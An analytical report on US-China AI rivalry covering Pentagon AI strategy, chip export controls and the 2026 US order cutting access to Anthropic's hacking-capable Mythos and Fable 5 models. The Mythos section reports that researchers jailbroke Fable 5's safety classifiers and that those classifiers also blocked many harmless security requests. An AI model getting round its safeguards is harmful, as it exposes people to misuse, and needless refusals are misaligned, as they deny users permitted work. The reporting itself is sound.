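Wars seem to influence what great powers buy. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Officials cited Ukraine as evidence that such weapons worked. In March 2026, nine days after the attack on Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own line in the budget. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Maven's contract had already grown to more than $1 billion in 2025, so the war probably strengthened an existing commitment.

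### "Speed wins"

Pete Hegseth signed the American strategy for military AI on January 9, 2026, seven weeks before the first strikes of the Iran war. In the Department of War memorandum, he ordered seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another is to find new ways of fighting with and against drone swarms. A third is to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A fourth would give all three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

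Much of the memorandum is about removing delays. New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any internal rule that the law does not require. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

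The unclassified text refers to an "AI arms race" but does not name China or any other rival, or describe any foreign system that the United States has to match. It measures success by how quickly American forces adopt AI. A Chinese reader could take it as a reason to hurry, but it is weak evidence that the Pentagon was responding to anything specific China had done. It lists data from two decades of military operations among the advantages that "no other military can replicate".

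Officials noticed within months that speed caused problems. Harper reported that the Pentagon was short of secure computing power, which it needs because it cannot train a model on secret data in ordinary commercial data centres. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that supply chains could sustain a rate of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years. Better software adds little once it can find targets faster than factories can replace missiles.

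### A lead that belongs to companies

The memorandum also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI, so that no supplier could forbid a lawful use. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks and had supplied the language functions in Maven. Anthropic had signed a contract in July 2025 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon asked it to drop those limits in 2026, and it refused.

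The Pentagon punished Anthropic by naming it a "supply chain risk", which requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Yet the military used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, according to press reports cited by CSIS. The National Security Agency also kept its access to the company's Mythos model. A recently departed senior official quoted by ChinaTechNews said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

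Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch, since connecting a new model to classified systems is a lot of work. That dependence did not last long, because SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks. The military used Grok, from Elon Musk's company, in Project Maven against Iran, according to a government legal brief quoted in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. An official said that the Pentagon had put a new Google model into service four days after its release. Palantir had similarly filled the gap when Google left Project Maven in 2018.

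The American government can usually find another supplier, as long as several companies are near the frontier of AI and at least one accepts its terms. Its position is weaker when only one company has a particular capability, as the agency's reliance on Mythos shows. Unlike these companies, the builders of the atomic bomb worked for the state and could not set conditions on the bomb's use. Chinese companies are less free than American ones to refuse their government. This may help China's armed forces adopt what the companies build, but it does not make the models better.

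The courts have partly sided with the Pentagon. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation of Anthropic under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that trains and updates a model has that ability, including the companies that replaced Anthropic.

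## Export controls on AI chips and China's answers, 2022 to 2026

American and Chinese AI models run on the same kinds of chips, and companies in the United States and a few friendly countries control the production of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has used that position to keep those chips out of China. It tried something similar with uranium in 1945 and failed when prospectors found more ore in the Soviet zone of Germany, but advanced chip factories are much harder to obtain than uranium ore.

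### Why a few companies matter so much

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips. The factories depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows the finest details. The Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The United States also claims the right to control foreign goods that depend on American technology, so it can forbid TSMC to make certain chips for Chinese customers.

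Training a frontier model takes many chips because it involves an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. The computer predicts a piece of text, measures the error, slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and repeats this over trillions of words. Suppose training takes 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, its best chip of 2023, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years, and finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, with links fast enough to make them work as one machine. The developer needs still more chips for experiments beforehand and for serving customers afterwards.

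### Four years of rules

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, and said it would normally refuse them. Its stated reason was that China used advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction and to improve the speed and accuracy of its military planning, decisions and autonomous systems. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls were meant to hold China back, and the United States set no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted, so the lack of Chinese concessions in the first years is not evidence that the controls failed.

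The department scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. But the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut that rate to 400 gigabytes a second on the A100 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, which became the H800.

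| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for A100-class chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters, which bars the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
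| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad | Tighter |

The department closed the link-speed gap with three rules in October 2023 (National Law Review). One blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, so outside factories needed an American licence to send them chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400. It was weak at training but had fast memory, which made it good at running finished models.

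In its last weeks the Biden administration issued another series of rules (Cleary 2025). The broadest rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, because chips sold to a third country could end up in China (Trade Compliance Resource Hub 2025). The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. On the same day it warned that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American law (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg).

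The largest loosening of the controls came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that China could buy the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, with a 25 percent fee going to the U.S. government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score. The U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government could charge an import tariff.

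The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, set the licence terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider licences for chips with a performance score below 21,000, which excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample, and the buyer had to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips, including remotely.

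By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military, which makes the approvals hard to reconcile with the military purpose of the controls. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

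### Where the controls stood in late 2026

Most of the approved chips never reached mainland China, because the Chinese government would not let them in. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies they could get limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should run their models on Chinese chips.

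Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its interim chief executive said on November 17, without giving a reason, that the company had no plans to send more (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

The day before, the Commerce Department had announced a rule against a different route, renting time on advanced chips in another country. Chinese companies could do this even when they could not buy the chips, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The rule aims to stop companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, from training advanced models this way. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that chips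 would be diverted, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that American officials are investigating for possible diversion of chips to China. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". But the administration had been divided over the sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), so the restrictions may change again.

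### Stockpiles and smugglers

Chinese companies first responded by buying the chips that were still legal. In the summer of 2023, before the second round of controls, four of the largest reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Smugglers also brought advanced chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On December 8, 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, American prosecutors revealed a case against a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s.

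Prices suggest that neither method met demand. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial Chinese market, about three times its price a year earlier, and one with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million. American controls do not fully explain the H200's price, because by then China was also restricting imports.

### Huawei, SMIC and the missing machines

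SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to work without extreme ultraviolet machines. Its older machines use light with a wavelength more than ten times longer, so it prints fine patterns in several passes, each adding some of the lines. Each extra pass costs money and adds a chance of misalignment, so more chips fail. Even so, SMIC used this method to make a chip for a phone Huawei released in August 2023, and the chip was more advanced than many in Washington had thought SMIC could produce in quantity.

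Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had a rated speed about 80 percent of that of Nvidia's H100. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling several million. The American export licences of early 2026 alone covered more than four times Huawei's estimated output. Some of Huawei's chips also contained silicon made in Taiwan. Analysts at CSIS estimated that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million dies for them, ordered through an intermediary. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) added checks on chip factories' customers.

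Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. In 2025 it introduced a system of 384 Ascend chips with about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system and about four times the electricity use. China has enough electricity to make this approach workable, but it requires more chips, which SMIC struggles to make.

### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as the best open American models. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on faster H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier.

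Much of the saving came from the model's design. V3 contains 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, choosing the parts that suit it. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, and wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data crossed the H800's slow links. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the training run cost $5.6 million. That widely quoted figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

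When DeepSeek followed V3 with a reasoning model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Many investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, although DeepSeek had trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia designed to stay just within the 2022 limits, which makes its success better evidence of a gap in the first rules than of how well the later ones worked. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Once DeepSeek had published its improved methods, American companies could apply them to far more chips than it had.

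### Giving models away

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights eleven days later. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that it was probably the best open-weight model in the world at the time. It has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), which makes it far too large to run on an ordinary computer.

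Releasing a model's weights suits a country short of chips, because users supply the chips to run it. A company that sells access to a closed model needs chips to answer every customer's question. Foreign businesses also like the price of open models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

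Offering free, downloadable models wins China users but gives it little leverage over them, because the maker can't cut off a model that someone has already downloaded. China may gain more from weakening American leverage, since a country with a good free model has less to fear from losing access to an American one. The US government is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

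### Rare earths

China's most effective reply was to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that go into the strong magnets in cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. On April 4, 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Within weeks some American and European car factories had to stop work for lack of magnets.

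In late September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a firm already on it. Ten days later China announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. These controls imitated the American rules on foreign goods that depend on American technology. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff. When he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on October 30, each side agreed to suspend its new rule for a year.

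The United States therefore gave up a new export control under pressure from a state that was behind it in AI. China's threat had several advantages over Truman's and Khrushchev's. China had already shown that it would carry out the threat, the harm reached factories within weeks, no other country could replace the supply for years, and China asked for something narrow. But the shock also worked against China by giving the United States and its allies a reason to finance their own mines and refineries, much as doubts about GPS had given China a reason to build BeiDou.

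China can still threaten to cut off American supplies of metals that chipmakers and arms makers use. In December 2024, a day after the American limits on memory, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025, and a year later it extended the suspension by only two months, to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

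### What Washington got for loosening

By 2025 the Trump administration was using its controls on chips to bargain with China as well as to hold it back. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that allowing H20 sales to China again was part of a deal to restart magnet shipments from China. If so, the United States traded access to a chip for supplies it had been buying freely until April.

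The H200 brought even less, as China announced no concession in return and then refused most of the chips. AsiaOne reported that after three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised, but it had made only a fraction of the other promised farm purchases and its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said China had learned to carry out its promises "step by step". Holding something back gives it a way to respond if Washington gets tougher. The truce runs out on January 10, 2027, unless the two leaders extend it.

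A government has little reason to rely on an offer of chips if it expects the seller to change its mind. The United States reversed its policy on the H20 twice within four months of 2025. A Chinese official who let companies depend on the H200 would have been trusting the United States not to reverse itself again. Shipments of the H200 stopped in November 2026.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. Because the leading open models are mostly Chinese, the gap between Chinese and American models has probably narrowed. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026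 put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 percent.

The gap between Chinese and American models can be larger in skills that matter to armed forces than it is on average. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese model scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The assessment is preliminary and dates from July 2026, so the gap may have changed since.

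The gap in computing power is much wider. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China had 15 percent, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. These figures are rough because nobody publishes a full list of clusters and sales of smuggled chips go unreported.

A country can have one-fifth of its rival's chips and still trail by only seven months. Suppose that more chips and better methods together multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by 12 every year in both countries. A country with one-fifth of the leader's power would then reach the leader's present level in log 5 ÷ log 12, or about 0.65 years (roughly eight months). If progress slowed to a factor of three a year, the same disadvantage would mean a lag of almost eighteen months. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that the controls have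 failed, because when progress is fast, even a large shortage of chips sets a country back only a few months.

Chips also determine how widely a country can use its AI models. With five times China's computing power, the United States can run about five times as many copies of an equally demanding model to serve customers or search for flaws in software. But armed forces need far fewer chips than internet companies do, and a few thousand smuggled chips could run a great deal of intelligence analysis. The stated purpose of the controls was to delay Chinese weapons and command systems, but no public evidence shows that they have delayed a particular one.

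### Do the controls preserve the lead or shorten it?

Supporters think the controls protect a lead that matters more as AI improves. The tripling of the H200's price, Liang's complaint, the small output of Huawei's chips and Chinese diplomacy all suggest the shortage is real. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that stopping "this spiral of additional export controls" was very important for China. Supporters also think the United States weakened its own policy through late rules, poor enforcement and the H200 licences.

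Critics think the controls push China to build chips it would otherwise have bought. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest in selling to China, but the argument does not depend on his motives. Before 2022 Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia, and Huawei had trouble finding customers for its AI chips. The controls gave Huawei a protected home market, which provided the money and experience to improve. They also seemed to confirm Chinese leaders' suspicion that the West wanted to hold China back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression".

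The chips in Hong Kong fit both views. Critics can argue that the controls destroyed China's trust in American suppliers and that a later offer could not restore it. Supporters can answer that a government that turns away 600,000 chips its companies want was always going to seek independence, so selling to it brings no lasting influence. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. As with the Soviet bomb, American actions probably changed the pace of an existing programme. So far the controls seem to have set China back some months in AI while speeding up its chip industry, and the two sides mostly disagree about which effect will prove larger.

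Better data on Chinese factories would help to settle this. If the critics are right, China's output of AI chips, adjusted for performance, should grow faster than Nvidia's and reach a substantial share of it within a few years. If the supporters are right, it should stay small, because SMIC lacks the machines while TSMC keeps improving. If the critics are right, Chinese spending on the chip industry should also have risen after October 2022 by more than the earlier trend predicts, and by more than spending on industries that China also wanted to build up but the United States did not restrict.

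It is unclear what Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them choose, but after four years of controls, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still preferred Nvidia. According to AsiaOne, they recently ordered more than three million units, worth over $35 billion at list prices, of a weaker Nvidia product that the rules still allow.

The November 2026 rule offers another test, provided the United States enforces it and H200 sales do not resume. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, their developers had probably relied heavily on rented chips. If the lag stays the same, Chinese chips, smuggling or better methods have made up for the loss of rented ones.

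## Claude Mythos and control of access to a hacking-capable model

Chip controls slow a rival's training. A government can also withhold a finished model, as the United States did in June 2026 with Claude Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws better than most human specialists. The order covered all foreigners, but it mainly affected friendly countries because Anthropic does not sell its models in China.

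### What Anthropic announced in April

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview and would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in widely used video software, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

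There is evidence of the model's skill from outside Anthropic, which sells it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will also produce a good hacking model, even if it doesn't intend to.

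Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone hostile had a similar model. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. At this stage Anthropic, rather than a government, was deciding who could use the model, although it was discussing the model with American officials.

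By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part of the work was now what came after, when people had to confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix (a patch) and get users to install it. On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. According to its announcement, these were in addition to the first 50, though some press reports gave 150 as the total. Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months.

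### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A week earlier Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough to release a model with such hacking skills to everyone. Fable 5 avoided this problem by blocking many security requests, even harmless ones, so its safety depended on users being unable to get around the blocks.

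Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. The company switched off both versions for everybody to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic explained on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

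The order came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). According to the official, the researchers had jailbroken Mythos, but Anthropic says it was Fable 5.

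Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that several weaker models found the same flaws when it tested them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named models that others could test. If its account is right, the jailbreak gave foreigners nothing they could not get from a Chinese company. But the order also covered the full abilities of Mythos 5, to which this argument does not apply.

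| Date in 2026 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the programme | About 150 more may join, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public gets Fable 5, a few partners get Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals | Anthropic switches both off for all customers |
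| June 26 | The government allows a partial release | More than 100 American institutions may use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day |
| Mid-July | Anthropic begins sending Mythos 5 abroad | Large British banks are still waiting |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos 5 | It does not have the newer version, 5.1 |
| October 6 | Anthropic opens three tiers of access | Qualifying security professionals can apply |

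### The National Security Agency loses access

The order also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the American government's codebreaking and hacking. The agency had been using Mythos Preview since at least April despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two anonymous sources, one of whom thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. The agency's red teams, which attack American networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, reportedly lost access because their right to use the model came through Project Glasswing. The order was meant to protect the government while it strengthened its defences, but it interrupted some of that work.

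The same episode produced a much-repeated claim about Mythos's power. According to Defense One, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that the model needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". The Economist quoted the remark, but its defence editor later wrote that an American official considered it a misunderstanding, and that the work had been an authorised test of internal networks. Breaking into a network with its owner's cooperation is easier than doing so from outside, so the remark is poor evidence of what Mythos could do to China.

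### What the allies were told

Most of what is known about the refusal to exempt allies comes from anonymous officials, and outlets copied one another's reports. The Telegraph was first to report that British prime minister Keir Starmer had asked for an exemption for British people and companies. One of its sources saw "zero chance" of success, a phrase repeated in other articles, such as City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The New York Post cited its own source, an administration official, who said that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 (a group of rich democracies), would be "completely illogical" (*Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026)). The refusal is fairly credible because the two newspapers relied on different sources.

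The G7 leaders were meeting in Evian, France, that week. The Financial Times reported that they were discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. A source told Rose, Rinke and colleagues at Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. But Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said nobody directly raised the suspension at a lunch on June 17 with President Trump and eleven technology executives. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes a friendly discussion about common standards and keeping China from winning. The leaders planned a September ministers' meeting on standards.

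The European Union also avoided a public quarrel. Its officials may have thought that complaining would delay the return of access, which would be a modest form of American influence. They may also have expected the order to be short-lived, as the official who spoke to Axios had suggested. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was blunter and said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers (Fortune (2026)).

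### How access came back

On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government lifted the controls entirely on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

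The controls had ended a week before NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8. Even so, Politico expected Trump to arrive with unusual leverage because Washington still influenced which allies got the best models, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. Anthropic was still clearing its foreign partners with the government, and the Commerce Department could restore the restrictions at any time. The leaders said almost nothing about this in public, and NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* contains a single clause about "adopting powerful AI models".

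Access to Mythos returned slowly for organisations outside the United States. In mid-July a British government adviser said only a few banks in Britain had the model, mostly the local branches of American ones. The head of one of the country's largest banks said big British lenders had no date for getting it, according to a report carried by Euronext. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, again asked the US government to be more cooperative.

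The eighteen-day order contributed to a longer delay, of about three months, for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, one of the organisations that Glasswing was supposed to help. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order blocked it days later (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). The European Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the agency did not get the newest version, 5.1.

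### What Washington got

Access control gives a state leverage if it can offer to restore access in return for something. No public report shows the United States making such an offer to an ally over Mythos. Officials described the order as a security measure. It would end when American systems were safer and Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and neither condition depended on anything Britain or the EU could do.

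The closest thing to a concession was Europe's decision to join Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The EU and several European governments signed up in late June, while they were still cut off from Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* described an exchange in which allies would get to use American software and AI infrastructure, and would provide access to their chip manufacturing and minerals.

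Washington had proposed Pax Silica months before anyone outside Anthropic knew about Mythos, and Europe had its own reasons to join, since Chinese limits on rare earths had stopped some of its car factories in 2025. Both facts weaken the argument that the shutdown drew Europeans in by showing them what they might lose by staying out. Signing did not get Europe quick access to Mythos, and the EU refused to bargain over the AI laws that the Trump administration dislikes. "Our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation," said Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, on July 1. He pointed out that the EU could meanwhile use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI.

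The United States therefore had two difficulties in turning Mythos into leverage over allies. First, the EU had a substitute from another American company. The United States could remove that option by restricting both companies' models, and it did limit the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that June. Second, the order also harmed Americans, because Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners. The Pentagon had a similar problem in 1991, when it had to stop degrading the GPS signal because its own troops were using civilian receivers. Better identity checks would make a future order more precise and a threat to cut off a single country more believable.

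The government had more success with Anthropic than with its allies. When the controls ended, the company promised designated agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic had been cooperating with official testers for almost two years, so some of this would have happened anyway. But the promises came straight after the government shut down Anthropic's best products, and they were much more specific than anything an ally promised.

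### Looking for a way around American models

European leaders were worried about depending on American technology before June. That month, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, presented a package of measures meant partly to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems (Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). Such packages take months to prepare, so the Mythos order cannot have started the worry. Mistral and the German defence company Helsing had already agreed in February 2025 to build military AI together.

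The shutdown greatly strengthened the case for these efforts. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported a rush of interest in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can keep running without another government's permission. Some of the people encouraging this interest stood to profit from it. Mensch, whose company sells the main European alternative, warned at the G7 that American companies would use common standards to entrench themselves abroad. A manager at Cohere, a Canadian competitor of these companies, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

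The warning could be right despite the commercial interest behind it, and officials with no products to sell had similar worries. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls so that nobody simply "imposed" them. Europe went ahead with its own satellites after a similar American letter about Galileo. A hacking model may be quicker to replace than a satellite system, because it needs no launches and its abilities come with general progress in AI. But a country still needs many chips to train one, and most of them are American designs.

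Chavez argued that Washington cannot credibly promise never to cut off its allies but can set clear rules for when it would. Such rules would have mattered for the June order. It came ten days after Trump signed an executive order that made government testing of new models voluntary and avoided any licensing, so foreign customers had no warning that they might need a licence to use a commercial product.

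### China's reply

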